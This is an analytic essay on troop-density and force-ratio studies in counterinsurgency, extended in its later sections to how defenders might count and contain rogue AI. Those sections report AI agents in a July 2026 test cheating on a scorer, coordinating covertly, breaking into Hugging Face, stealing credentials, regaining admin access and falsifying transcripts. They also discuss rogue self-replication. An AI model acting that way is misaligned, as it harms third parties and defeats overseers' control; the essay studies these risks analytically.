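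*A Historical Basis for Force Requirements in Counterinsurgency* (Goode 2010) examines how many troops a government needs to stop violence from rising and then reduce it. Goode identified three main influences on that number: the size of the population, the intensity of the insurgency, and the share of the force that comes from the country itself. A force with more local members can be smaller.

Goode also warned against using an army's peak strength, because armies often keep growing after they have largely beaten an insurgency. Most of the other studies relied on peak figures anyway, since yearly numbers were scarce before the Center for Army Analysis built its database.

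Goode's minimum of 2.8 soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants is far below the field manual's 20 and barely above the 2.3 police officers per 1,000 that Quinlivan gave for the peacetime United States. But this minimum rises with the level of violence, so a planner can't use it without estimating how violent the war will be.

Kneece and colleagues studied 41 large counterinsurgencies from the same database and counted a war as a success if the insurgents did not defeat the government's forces militarily. They concluded that 20 per 1,000 was indeed a minimum, but that a government wanting high confidence of success might need 40 to 50.

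Jeffrey Friedman assembled the largest dataset. He took 171 of the 173 insurgencies since the First World War listed by the political scientists Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson, and used 400 further sources to add troop numbers, insurgent numbers and the size of the area of operations. Neither the total number of troops nor the number per square kilometre had a statistical relationship with the outcome, but the number of troops per inhabitant in the area of operations correlated weakly with government success. Friedman found no support for a threshold at 20 troops per 1,000 inhabitants. Forces with 80 per 1,000 were less than twice as likely to succeed as forces with 8.

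### Two curves over the same range

The equation that Kneece and colleagues fitted to their cases is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−z), with z = −0.766 + 0.047 × density,

where P is the chance of avoiding military defeat. At 16 per 1,000, z is almost exactly zero and P is 50 per cent. At 40 per 1,000, z is 1.11 and P is 75 per cent, so the equation does produce their two headline figures. Applied to all 41 wars in their case table, it predicts that governments would avoid defeat in 27.4 of them. They avoided it in 27.

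The equation fits less well when the wars are sorted by density. In the table below, densities are rounded to whole numbers.

| Density per 1,000 | Wars | Won | Indecisive | Lost | Avoided defeat | Equation's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0% | 38% |
| 10 to 19 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 60% | 47% |
| 20 to 39 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 88% | 66% |
| 40 and over | 17 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 82% | 89% |

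Governments did better as density rose to about 20, but higher densities brought no further benefit. This contradicts the advice to aim for 40 to 50. Kneece and colleagues supported that advice by saying that only half of the eight wars between 20 and 40 were successes, against 83 per cent of the wars at 40 or more. But they counted only outright victories in the first group and included indecisive wars in the second. If indecisive wars count as successes in both groups, the lower-density group did slightly better. If they count as successes in neither, the two groups did about equally well. The case for 40 to 50 therefore depends on the smooth curve, whose formula makes it keep rising.

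The six defeats below 10 per 1,000 are consistent with a threshold, but six cases are too few to tell whether low troop numbers caused the defeats. They include Batista's Cuba, white-ruled Rhodesia and the Dutch in Indonesia, governments that may have had few troops for the same reasons they lost, such as poverty, isolation or lack of local support.

Friedman's result covers a range from 5 to 80 troops per 1,000 inhabitants, and the equation can be calculated over the same range. The troop numbers below are for an area of operations with 10 million inhabitants. The last column makes the simplifying assumption that each doubling of the force adds an equal share of Friedman's 15 points.

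| Density per 1,000 | Troops | Chance on the curve of Kneece and colleagues | Points gained since 5 per 1,000 | Most that Friedman's result allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50,000 | 37% | | |
| 10 | 100,000 | 43% | 6 | 4 |
| 20 | 200,000 | 54% | 17 | 8 |
| 40 | 400,000 | 75% | 38 | 11 |
| 80 | 800,000 | 95% | 58 | 15 |

Increasing the force from 50,000 to 800,000 gains 58 points on one estimate and fewer than 15 on the other. Each point takes about 13,000 additional soldiers in the first case and at least 50,000 in the second. Both studies measure force by density in the area of operations, but a government deciding whether to send reinforcements would draw very different conclusions from them.

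### What counts as a defeat

Much of the gap comes from how researchers scored the wars. Kneece and colleagues compared five research teams' scores for 36 conflicts. All the teams agreed on only 11. One team dissented on 12 more, and the teams were divided on the other 13.

Lyall and Wilson call a war a draw if the government must grant some, but not all or nearly all, of the insurgents' demands. Hossack scores military and political results separately. Both approaches are sensible, but neither settles how to classify a case like French Algeria, where the army had badly weakened the insurgents by the time France granted independence. Most teams call the war a French failure. Kneece and colleagues call it indecisive, and their definition counts indecisive outcomes as successes.

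They acknowledge that their result depends on this. Five wars that they scored as indecisive are failures in many other data sets, and rescoring them makes the link between density and outcome statistically insignificant. In at least six of their nine indecisive wars, the insurgents' side eventually came to power: French Algeria, Portuguese Angola and Mozambique, American-backed South Vietnam, Namibia under South African rule, and East Timor under Indonesian rule. If these six count as defeats, the share of governments that avoided defeat no longer rises steadily above 10 per 1,000. It is 60 per cent at 10 to 19 per 1,000, 50 per cent at 20 to 39 and 65 per cent at 40 or more.

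If only outright victories count, the shares are 50, 50 and 53 per cent. When Kneece and colleagues tested this definition, they found a relationship between density and victory, but chance alone would produce one as strong about 25 times in 100, compared with about once in 100 for avoiding defeat. The tie-down ratio, which they distrusted, came closer to statistical significance for victory, at 8 times in 100.

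Their definition is reasonable for estimating how large an army the United States needed, since soldiers could not have prevented the 1974 revolution in Lisbon that led Portugal to give up its colonies. But governments fight insurgencies to keep political control, so the "75 per cent chance of success" could mislead a planner. It includes wars like Algeria, where France had 57 soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants and still left.

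### Country or area of operations

The choice of population can change a comparison between two wars. *Counterinsurgency Force Ratios*, a US military study, uses Algeria and Kenya to show gaps in the density rules. Britain defeated the Mau Mau rebellion in Kenya with 10 soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants of the whole country, while France failed in Algeria with 57. Kneece and colleagues counted only the 1.5 million people in the part of Kenya where the fighting took place, which raised its density to 48. Algeria stayed at 57 because they treated the whole country as the area of operations. The adjustment explains how Britain won with a low national density, but not why France failed with a high one.

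Counting only the area of operations makes sense, because troops far from the fighting protect nobody there. But it also makes the measure depend partly on how the war is going. If a rebellion stays in one province, the denominator is a small population, so troop density is high. If it spreads across the country, which is a sign that the rebels are winning, density is low even with an army of the same size.

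The choice of which population to count seems to matter. In their case table, Kneece and colleagues counted the entire population in 12 of 41 wars, and governments won one of these and lost seven. In the other 29, they counted only part of the country, and governments won 17 and lost seven. Large forces may have helped contain some of those rebellions, so the difference may not be purely an artefact. But some of the apparent benefit of troop density must come from comparing contained rebellions with national ones.

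Researchers also have to decide which people to count. For Northern Ireland, Kneece and colleagues left out the Protestant majority because they judged that the insurgents had no influence over it. This halved the population counted and doubled the force density, although British soldiers and local police were working in Protestant areas too.

Even the troop numbers are uncertain. One table in the report lists Peru's density as 43 per 1,000 and another lists it as 12, because the first is based on a force of 550,000 and the second on a much smaller one. The report also lists South Vietnam's density as both 91 and 63.

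### Counting insurgents

Moore (2013), in *Counterinsurgency force ratio*, explains that researchers came to compare troop numbers with population because nobody can know precisely how many insurgents there are. Kneece and colleagues considered estimates of insurgent numbers too poor for statistical analysis. They asked whether to count a teenager paid to bury one bomb or a woman who smuggles supplies as an insurgent. In half of the wars they checked, the British and American databases differed by a factor of two on the number of insurgents.

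Woodford thinks this objection goes too far. If every estimate were half the true number, the recorded ratios would all be double their true values, but governments with higher ratios would still win more often. He adds that researchers generally took the figures as reported, which makes a systematic bias less likely.

His argument works if the error is the same in every war. A planner would still need to know its size, because if insurgents were always undercounted by half, a rule that appears as 10:1 in the data would really be 5:1. Random errors are a bigger problem for the analyst because they make extra troops look less useful than they are, as in the battle data. An error connected to the outcome would be worse. Suppose two governments each have 50,000 soldiers and face 10,000 insurgents. One wins, captures the rebels' records and learns the true number. The other loses, having counted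 only the 5,000 full-time fighters. The data then show a victory at 5:1 and a defeat at 10:1, although the real ratio was 5:1 in both wars.

### Reinforcing a losing war

Governments tend to reinforce wars that are going badly. Friedman partly allowed for this by using statistical controls to compare wars with similar recorded conditions. The tie-down ratio was significantly related to the outcome only with these controls. This would be expected if governments sent their largest forces to the hardest wars, since the benefit of extra soldiers would be hidden until hard wars were compared with other hard wars.

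Controls can account only for recorded conditions. If a government sends 50,000 more troops because its spies report that a provincial garrison is about to change sides, no data set contains the report, and the war looks like any other war with 50,000 more troops. Friedman's estimate of under 15 points is therefore probably too low if the heavily reinforced wars were harder in ways that no one recorded. It could be too high if strong states send more soldiers and also govern better.

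Kneece and colleagues found that governments were more likely to be defeated when forces from a developed country fought on their side, an apparent example of selection. One reason they suggest is that rich countries usually send combat troops only after other help has failed, so the troops would be there because the war was going badly. Another is that local people may see foreign troops as occupiers, in which case their presence would do harm. These explanations lead to opposite advice about sending troops, and the statistics do not distinguish between them.

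### What the soldiers do

Large studies have been rare since Friedman's. Woodford wrote in 2016 that the last one sponsored by the US government had ended in 2010. A later article, *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies*, examined whether the required troop density depends on how a government fights and whether it is fighting at home or abroad. Strategies focused on the population needed more troops than strategies aimed at the insurgents, because protecting or coercing civilians takes many people. Among foreign interventions, those that tried to win over the population needed fewer troops than those that relied on coercion.

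The last result contradicts the common view that winning "hearts and minds" requires the most resources. But the article reuses the densities and scores of Kneece and colleagues, so it relies on the same disputed choices. Dividing 41 wars by strategy and type of intervention also leaves only a few in each group, and foreign armies may choose persuasion where the population is already friendlier.

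Lyall and Wilson studied 286 insurgencies since 1800 and found that governments usually won in the nineteenth century but became much less successful after the First World War. They attributed much of the decline to mechanisation. Soldiers who marched and bought food locally had to deal with the inhabitants every day, while soldiers who drive out from a supplied base meet fewer people and learn less about who the insurgents are. Without that knowledge, an army is more likely to punish the wrong people and create new enemies.

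They also compared two American divisions in Iraq in 2003 and 2004, one heavily mechanised and the other with far more soldiers on foot, and found support for their argument. The evidence is not conclusive, because nationalism, radio and foreign support for rebels also spread during the twentieth century. But if they are right, two forces with the same troop density can differ greatly in how many useful conversations their soldiers have with civilians, which is part of a soldier's job in a counterinsurgency.

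### The surge in Iraq

In December 2009, researchers from five organisations met to discuss why their results differed. They recommended that future work use local data from individual wars instead of comparing whole countries. Iraq offered the most detailed data. Kneece and colleagues describe three operations that took place there before the reinforcements of 2007.

| City | Time | Inhabitants | American and Iraqi forces | Density per 1,000 | Insurgent attacks |
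|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramadi | Winter 2005 | 400,000 | 2,800 | 7 | Rose |
| Tal Afar | Autumn 2005 | 150,000 | 4,200 | 28 | Fell 54% |
| Al Qaim | Winter and spring 2006 | 200,000 | 3,200 | 16 | Fell more than 70% |

An infantry officer in Ramadi said that his side had too few soldiers to convince residents that they would stay, so insurgents returned to punish anyone who had cooperated. Ramadi had the lowest troop density of the three cities that Kneece and colleagues compared, and it did worst. But attacks fell further in Al Qaim than in Tal Afar, even though Al Qaim had little more than half the troop density. Kneece and colleagues also chose the three cities to illustrate their point.

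President Bush sent reinforcements to Iraq in early 2007, in what became known as the surge. Commanders moved many of these troops out of large bases and into small posts among the population. Violence fell sharply in the second half of the year. Kneece and colleagues calculate that force density in the area of operations rose from 15 per 1,000 residents in July 2005 to 22.6 in July 2007. Most of the increase came from Iraqi soldiers and police.

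By their equation, that increase raises the chance of avoiding defeat from 48 to 57 per cent. By Friedman's estimate, it raises it by perhaps two percentage points. Neither gain is large enough to explain such a rapid fall in violence, so something besides troop numbers probably contributed.

One possible explanation for the decline in violence in Iraq is the Awakening, in which Sunni tribes and former insurgents turned against al-Qaeda and began to guard their own neighbourhoods for American pay. Another is that sectarian killing had already separated Sunnis from Shiites in much of Baghdad and left fewer people to attack. In 2012 Stephen Biddle, Jeffrey Friedman and Jacob Shapiro tested these explanations with declassified records of local violence and 70 interviews with people who had served in the coalition. They found little support for the second explanation and concluded that the surge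 and the Awakening were both necessary. Earlier tribal revolts against al-Qaeda had failed because nobody protected the men who changed sides, which the additional troops could now do.

Defections can matter more than reinforcements. Suppose 400,000 soldiers and police face 40,000 insurgents, a ratio of 10:1. If 10,000 insurgents change sides, 410,000 face 30,000, and the ratio rises to 13.7:1. To reach that ratio through reinforcement, the government would need about 147,000 more soldiers. Each defector therefore raises the ratio as much as nearly 15 recruits would, and also brings knowledge of his former comrades.

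The local records are better evidence than a comparison of Malaya with Chechnya, because the country, the year and the enemy are largely the same. But commanders chose where to send the extra battalions, and Iraq is only one war. The fall in violence didn't settle the political conflict. The Islamic State, which grew out of al-Qaeda in Iraq, captured Mosul in 2014.

### Afghanistan in 2021

In 2016 the Afghan government had about 170,000 soldiers and airmen, or 320,000 including the police, according to The Dupuy Institute. Lawrence estimated from the number of violent incidents that between 60,000 and 80,000 full-time and part-time insurgents were active. He warned that the estimate involved a lot of comparing unlike things. The resulting ratio of government forces to insurgents was between 4:1 and 5:1 with the police and between 2:1 and 3:1 without them.

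In July 2021, as the last American troops were leaving, President Biden contrasted 300,000 well-equipped Afghan troops with about 75,000 Taliban, a ratio of 4:1. The Taliban captured their first provincial capital on 6 August and entered Kabul on 15 August.

The Afghan government's 4:1 ratio was poor by the standards of counterinsurgency, even though it exceeded the 3:1 rule for attackers and the government was mostly defending. In Lawrence's data, governments facing a broadly popular rebellion lost every war they fought at 5:1 or less. Afghanistan had about 40 million people, so 300,000 troops and police amounted to 7.5 per 1,000 inhabitants. In the data of Kneece and colleagues, all six governments with fewer than 10 per 1,000 lost.

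Even this ratio overstated the government's strength. Khalid Payenda, the finance minister until a few days before the collapse, told the BBC that most of the 300,000 did not exist. Commanders reported soldiers who had deserted, died or never served, and kept their pay. He thought the official number might have been about six times the real one, in which case the government would have had some 50,000 people against 75,000 Taliban, a ratio of 0.7:1. Payenda had reasons to blame the generals, and nobody has an exact count, but American inspectors had warned about ghost soldiers for years.

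The rolls can overstate the fighting force in several ways, and the combined effect can be large even if no single shortfall looks disastrous. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60 per cent of the names belong to real people, 70 per cent of those people are at their posts, and half of those at their posts are willing to fight. That leaves 21 per cent, or 63,000 of the 300,000, and the ratio falls from 4:1 to 0.84:1 before any fighting.

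The share of troops willing to fight can also collapse quickly. In August 2021, an Afghan soldier had to guess whether the men at the next post would resist, because a garrison that fought alone would probably be overrun. The American withdrawal had removed most of the air support and the contractors who maintained the government's aircraft, so isolated posts could no longer count on ammunition or rescue. Local commanders and elders negotiated surrenders with the Taliban, and each surrender gave the next garrison another reason to make a deal. Some units, especially the commandos, fought hard until the end.

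The historical data sets record troop strengths much like those on the Afghan rolls. Afghanistan counts as a defeat at 4:1 if a researcher enters 300,000 troops, but at less than 1:1 if the researcher enters 50,000. If corrupt or unpopular governments inflate their numbers more than others do, many of the defeated armies in the data were much smaller than recorded, and the data will understate the benefit of real soldiers.

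## What would be counted in a conflict with rogue AI

A company that runs AI systems can usually list the copies it has started, unlike the Afghan government, which had ghost soldiers on its rolls. But nobody knows how much strength each copy adds.

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task on its own, using tools such as a web browser. One model can power thousands of agents at once, because each agent is another running copy of the same software. No war between people and rogue AI has taken place, so there is no collection of cases like HERO's battles. The nearest evidence comes from incidents in 2026 in which agents acted against their operators' instructions. The largest documented one is the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

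### The counts from July 2026

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could break into software. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, and it intended each agent to work in isolation. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

Two staff members of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the test's designers had unintentionally included many impossible tasks. Agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat, found a place where they could leave messages for one another, and pooled their results. They attacked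 Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) counts the attackers' actions, because the company did not yet know who or what was behind them. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 also counts the server worker programs that the agents took over.

| What was counted | Number | Who counted it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents started in the tests | Tens of thousands | Wijk and colleagues |
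| Agents that used the message board | About 1,200 | Wijk and colleagues |
| Agents that joined the attack | About 700 | Wijk and colleagues |
| Main coordinators of the attack | 11 | Wijk and colleagues |
| AI models behind the agents | 2 | OpenAI |
| Attackers' actions on record | Over 17,000 | Hugging Face |
| Worker programs that ran the agents' commands | 41 | OpenAI |

The attacking force therefore numbered 2, 11, 700 or tens of thousands, depending on what one counts. Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't give the number of responders, so the best-documented attack of this kind has no known force ratio.

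### Why 700 agents were not 700 soldiers

A few agents took the decisive steps. One found Hugging Face users' passwords and access keys exposed on the internet. The next morning the same agent found a way to make the company's servers give up private data, and another agent confirmed the method and shared it. The proportion of agents on the message board who took part in the attack then rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent. The final headcount of 700 was partly a result of the breakthrough, much as a general sends reserves where an attack is already succeeding. Comparing attacks by final headcount would therefore overstate how much the number of agents contributed to their success.

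Copies of one model also tend to try the same approaches. Suppose each agent has a 1 per cent chance of finding a way in. If 700 agents search independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^700, or 99.9 per cent. If they fall into seven groups of 100 and all the agents in a group try the same thing, there are only seven independent attempts, and the chance is 1 − 0.99^7, or about 7 per cent. These figures are invented, but duplication was a real problem in July, when the agent that organised much of the early work complained of "too many duplicate efforts".

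Numbers helped in some ways. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached results that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing the test, because the results would help the others. Some recruited volunteers who had little computing budget left. In Kress and Talmor's models, attackers were much stronger when they were willing to take losses, and some of these agents were willing to lose everything. But the investigators say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

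The end of the attack doesn't settle the question either. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators. The investigators suspect that an outside process killed them but do not know. Activity fell sharply, and on 13 July Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. The attack may have faded because it lost its coordinators, because it lost hundreds of other agents, or because the agents had found nothing useful about the scorer.

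Even the count of 1,200 took unusual effort, because the investigators had over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words long, and had to leave most of the reading to AI agents that made mistakes. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had falsified, though the investigators found only small tests of the method.

### Candidates for strength

The number of running copies depends on how much compute each one uses. A rogue AI with enough hardware to run 1,000 copies of a strong model might instead run 20,000 copies of a weaker one on the same hardware. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist. That figure is an upper bound and assumes the agents run on models that use little compute, so they would be less capable than the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

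Compute is a better measure than headcount because it is harder to inflate. In July OpenAI gave its agents different budgets, so some could work for days and others ran out sooner. The agent that started the main message board handed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger remaining budget. That agent later directed hundreds of others, but the two count equally in a headcount. Compute can still mislead, since a large budget spent on a bad idea achieves nothing. The agents in July wrongly believed that a scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, and they could have passed with answers they had worked out on the first night.

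An attacker's speed matters most in relation to the defender's. Once the agents could run commands on one Hugging Face worker program, they gained administrator-level access to several groups of servers in less than 13 hours, over a weekend. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July, a week after it ended. The delay was partly due to a staff decision. A monitoring tool had raised an alarm about related activity on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that they did not need to stop the test. For a defender against AI, the equivalent of NATO moving its reserves in time is noticing the attack and having someone with the authority to stop it.

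Skill is as hard to measure as Dupuy's combat effectiveness value. A developer can at least test a model before releasing it, but the tests are less reliable than they look. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* quotes METR's finding that agents "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks.

The July attack suggests that access may be the most important of these quantities and the hardest to express as a ratio. Access means control of money, people, machines or the passwords to them. One working password is as useful to seven agents as to 700, and cancelling it shuts out all 700 at once. Lanchester's equations, by contrast, assume that each shot removes at most one enemy. In July a single shared method gave hundreds of agents access within hours, and Hugging Face cut off all the remaining ones by cancelling their access. A force ratio could therefore become badly wrong within hours.

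Counting people is just as misleading on the human side. The three investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing in six days. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse its record of the attack in hours, a job it says would usually take days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. The company then switched to a model it could run on its own computers.

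Defenders who count AI systems in their strength must also consider whether those systems are reliable. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack and later did most of the reading for the investigators. Wijk and colleagues found no case in which it lied to them, but could not rule out that it had. They also found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying.

### Copies, machines or people

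In a conflict with rogue AI, defenders would count copies of the AI instead of insurgents in the tie-down ratio, and machines where copies could be hiding instead of inhabitants in troop density. They could also count the people or organisations the AI could harm.

Suppose 400 investigators are looking for 10,000 copies of a rogue AI. In one case, the copies need specialised machines, of which the world has 1 million. In the other, the AI is a smaller model that runs on any of 100 million home computers. All these figures are invented.

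| Measure | Specialised machines | Home computers |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue copies | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Investigators per copy | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Machines that could hold a copy | 1 million | 100 million |
| Investigators per 1,000 machines | 0.4 | 0.004 |

The tie-down ratio is the same in both cases, but investigators have a hundred times as much to search in the second. But a model small enough to run on a home computer is normally less capable than one that needs a data centre. A rogue AI might also rent time on a company's commercial service under a false name. The defenders would then have to search customer accounts, and the company could close the AI's account as soon as it was found.

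IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, warning that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a "persistent botnet", a lasting network of hijacked computers. He made this forecast while arguing for slower AI development. The article also reports that officials had found no evidence of malicious AI behind a series of American computer failures in November. If Amodei is right, the number of machines to be searched would matter far more than the number of agents.

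Some harms depend on people more than machines. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what AI models can do, and its *Incident Report* describes agents in one test that took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that agents in an outside company's October 2026 safety test probed the research group's website and impersonated its staff, but did not reach any private data. One agent can send convincing messages to thousands of people, so the defence has to reach each of them, much as the guards in the invented district of 300 villages had to protect every village.

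### Who attacks and who defends

An AI that breaks into a defended computer system is the attacker, as in a conventional assault. When people search for copies of an AI that has spread to many computers, they are the attackers, and their task resembles counterinsurgency. People who remove an AI from computers they own are in a stronger position than they would be in either kind of war, because they control the site, the power supply and the model.

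The 3:1 rule is relevant only to the first situation, and even there its logic fits badly. A defender in battle has an advantage because attackers must leave cover and come under fire. An agent whose break-in fails usually loses little unless the failure gives it away, and it can try again. When Hugging Face's systems rejected some of the agents as bots, those agents looked for other routes.

Two points from the study of battles carry over better. First, the attacker chooses where to strike. A company with 300 internet-connected systems has to secure all of them, while an attacker needs only one weak one, so the defender's total strength is a poor guide to its strength at the point of attack. Second, the ground limits how many attackers can act at once. The agents met a similar limit in early July, when their heavy traffic brought down an internal OpenAI service. The resulting investigation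 shut them out for a few days. A larger attacking force is also easier to notice.

One incident shows how much owning the computers helps people who want to remove an AI. From May to early July, agents that were supposed only to read the internet used an obscure German programming wiki to exchange answers. TechSpot reports 14,666 edits under 3,103 agent names, though one agent can use several names, so this is a poor count of agents. According to researchers quoted in Import AI (2026), activity plummeted a day after OpenAI found out, probably because the company had stepped in, and the wiki's owners did not have to outnumber the agents.

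In the first hours of 20 July, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and closed the channels the agents had used for messages. By 23 July OpenAI reported that it had shut down everything running on the agents' family of models, but on 29 July it found one more version still in use. Stopping running copies was also not enough, because on 19 July agents running on a different model had found keys and tools left behind by earlier agents and used them to regain administrator access. A count of the opposition would have had to include saved versions of the model and whatever the agents had written down, as well as running copies.

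### Rogue replication

The situation closest to an insurgency is rogue replication, in which an AI copies itself to computers outside its developer's control, obtains money or machines to keep running, and makes more copies. In July the agents sent commands to Hugging Face's machines, but their models ran on OpenAI's, so OpenAI could stop them by shutting down its own systems. That would not stop a model that had copied itself elsewhere.

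Replication inside a company is a possible first step. According to 80,000 Hours, METR's 2026 study found that agents at all four companies it examined could start "minimal rogue deployments", which means running on the company's hardware without its permission. 80,000 Hours suggests that an agent might do this without any ambition to rule, because its training rewards it for finishing its task by any available means and extra compute helps with most tasks. The finding covers only starting such a deployment, which is much easier than keeping one going while people are looking for it.

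For an AI that replicates, a count on one day is less informative than two rates, how fast it gains machines and how fast people find and clear them. Suppose 1,000 machines hold rogue copies, the AI gains 20 per cent more each week, and the defenders then clear 10 per cent of the total. After ten weeks there are 1,000 × (1.2 × 0.9)^10, or about 2,160. If the defenders clear 25 per cent instead, there are about 350. Both cases start with the same number of copies, and they could also start with the same number of defenders if the higher clearing rate comes from better detection. Troop density is a more relevant measure here than the tie-down ratio, because the effort required depends more on how many machines must be searched than on how many hold copies. The figure of 20 per 1,000 does not carry over, since it counts soldiers and police who guard villages and streets.

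Copies of an AI have a weakness that insurgents lack, because they need hardware and electricity whenever they run, and large models need specialised chips that a limited number of companies own. An insurgent can hide his rifle, work in a shop for six months and then decide to fight again. An AI can also lie dormant as a stored file, but it cannot do anything until someone or something runs it again.

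### What would count as winning

In September 2026 a United Nations scientific panel defined loss of control as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The article also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that OpenAI had lost control of "a big chunk" of its own computing infrastructure. OpenAI reported administrator access to parts of its research systems, including a cloud service, and said that customer data and products were unaffected.

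The people defending against a rogue AI could have at least three aims: to block a seizure of power, to shut down every copy, or to limit the harm. The outcome of the July attack depends on which aim is used to judge it. The agents were trying to pass a test, so there was no seizure of power to block. OpenAI stopped the model, although it overlooked one version for several days. The defenders did worse at limiting harm, because the agents took passwords and private data and copied some of that data to public pages, though Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. The agents also failed at their own aim, since they never found a general way to fool the scorer. HERO's researchers had the same difficulty judging the outcome of battles in which a defender carried out his orders and then gave up the ground.

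Shutting down every copy is the most demanding aim. If there are 10,000 copies and the defenders have a 99.9 per cent chance of finding each one, they will miss about ten on average, and their chance of finding them all is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. A government that wants to keep political control can often tolerate a few guerrillas in the mountains, and Kneece and colleagues would count such a war as a success. Similarly, if the aim is to limit harm, ten weak copies with no money may be tolerable, but if they can replicate, the defenders have only gained time.

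Blocking a seizure of power depends less on how many copies of the AI there are than on what they control. A thousand copies that run a payment system or an electricity grid could be more dangerous than a million that send spam. Defenders with this aim would count the critical systems and estimate how many the AI would have to hold at once, as Mearsheimer counted the corridors through West Germany.

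The incidents that companies disclose will also be an uneven record. Hindustan Times reports that on 18 November OpenAI described an agent that had written programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but had never run them. A list of incidents might give that agent and the attack on Hugging Face one entry each. The list would include only incidents that somebody noticed and chose to publish, so it would miss an AI that hid successfully, just as lists of battles leave out the attacks that generals decided not to make.

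## How much advantage the defenders of human control would need

Nobody appears to have worked out how much obedient AI, measured in compute or copies, people would need to defeat a given amount of rogue AI. The closest result comes from a model of population growth. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) calculate what share of AI activity must benefit people for the human population to keep growing as AI spreads.

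They count AI in fixed amounts of compute, each enough to run one copy of a reference model. An aligned unit spends part of its resources on a service to people, such as public health. A self-directed unit spends everything on making more copies of itself. Let b be the benefit of one aligned unit to human population growth, h the harm done by one self-directed unit, and f the aligned share of all units. AI then helps people on balance when

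f × b > (1 − f) × h, which means f ÷ (1 − f) > h ÷ b.

The required ratio of aligned to self-directed AI is therefore h, the harm done by one self-directed unit, divided by b, the benefit from one aligned unit. If h is 3 and b is 1, people need a ratio of 3:1, or an aligned share of 75 per cent. This matches the attacker's 3:1 rule only because of the numbers chosen for the example. The requirement is lower if AI's influence has a ceiling, because natural population growth can then offset some of the harm. If that growth is worth 1 on the same scale, the required share falls to (3 − 1) ÷ (3 + 1), or 50 per cent.

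Nobody has measured these harms and benefits. Lo and Zhao test required shares from 10 to 90 per cent, or ratios from 1:9 to 9:1, and call their thresholds theoretical conditions. Their model does not include fighting, so it leaves out surprise and concealment.

The aligned share can shrink without any attack. In the model, AI systems sometimes fail together, and people restart the ones that have served them well. This favours aligned AI only if people can recognise it and the AI cannot easily restart itself. Lo and Zhao tested 400,000 random combinations of assumptions, and natural selection among AI systems produced a large enough aligned share in 2.4 per cent of them. When they made four of the assumptions more favourable, the figure rose to 99.7 per cent. These percentages reflect the ranges they chose and are not real-world odds, but they show how much the result depends on the assumptions.

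Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models people and AI bargaining over a fixed stock of resources, and measures people's strength by the damage they could do. Suppose the AI neither needs nor cares about people and makes resources ten times as productive. People then need a tenth of the resources to be as well off as before AI, but the AI has a reason to accept that deal only if people could otherwise destroy more than a tenth of what it could produce. As AI becomes more productive, the same damage becomes a smaller fraction of its output, so people would need ever greater destructive power to keep the same bargain.

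### Holding most of the resources

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Paul Christiano, 2019) makes the best-known argument that a majority would be enough to keep human control. Suppose rogue AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and people control the rest. People can divide their share into 99 parts, each as large as the rogue AI's. If each part can copy whatever the rogue AI does to gain influence, each should end up with as much influence as the rogue AI, so people should keep 99 per cent in total. The argument does not depend on the 99-to-1 ratio, so a side that starts with 60 per cent should also keep 60 per cent.

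Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, treats this as a plausible default and lists ways it could fail. The most important is that people may not know how to build capable AI that does what they intend. A rogue AI could then gain influence by building better AI, and people could not safely copy that strategy. Another is that many people care less about the distant future than an AI might, so they would spend resources that it would invest. He expects this difference to give the AI a one-time advantage without changing the basic argument.

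Copying also takes time. If a rogue AI attacks before anyone knows it exists, the other 99 per cent may never get the chance to respond. And people can't copy every strategy. An AI that releases a deadly pathogen doesn't risk infection, but people who did the same would kill the population they want to protect.

*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), by the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak on the blog Windows on Theory, makes a similar argument about compute. Barak divides compute into what attackers use, what defenders use to keep people safe, and what everyone else uses for profit. He argues that people could survive a misaligned superintelligence as long as the defenders' intelligence dominates the attackers'. He accepts that the "safe ratios" could change, since AI may not help both sides equally, and he gives no number for them.

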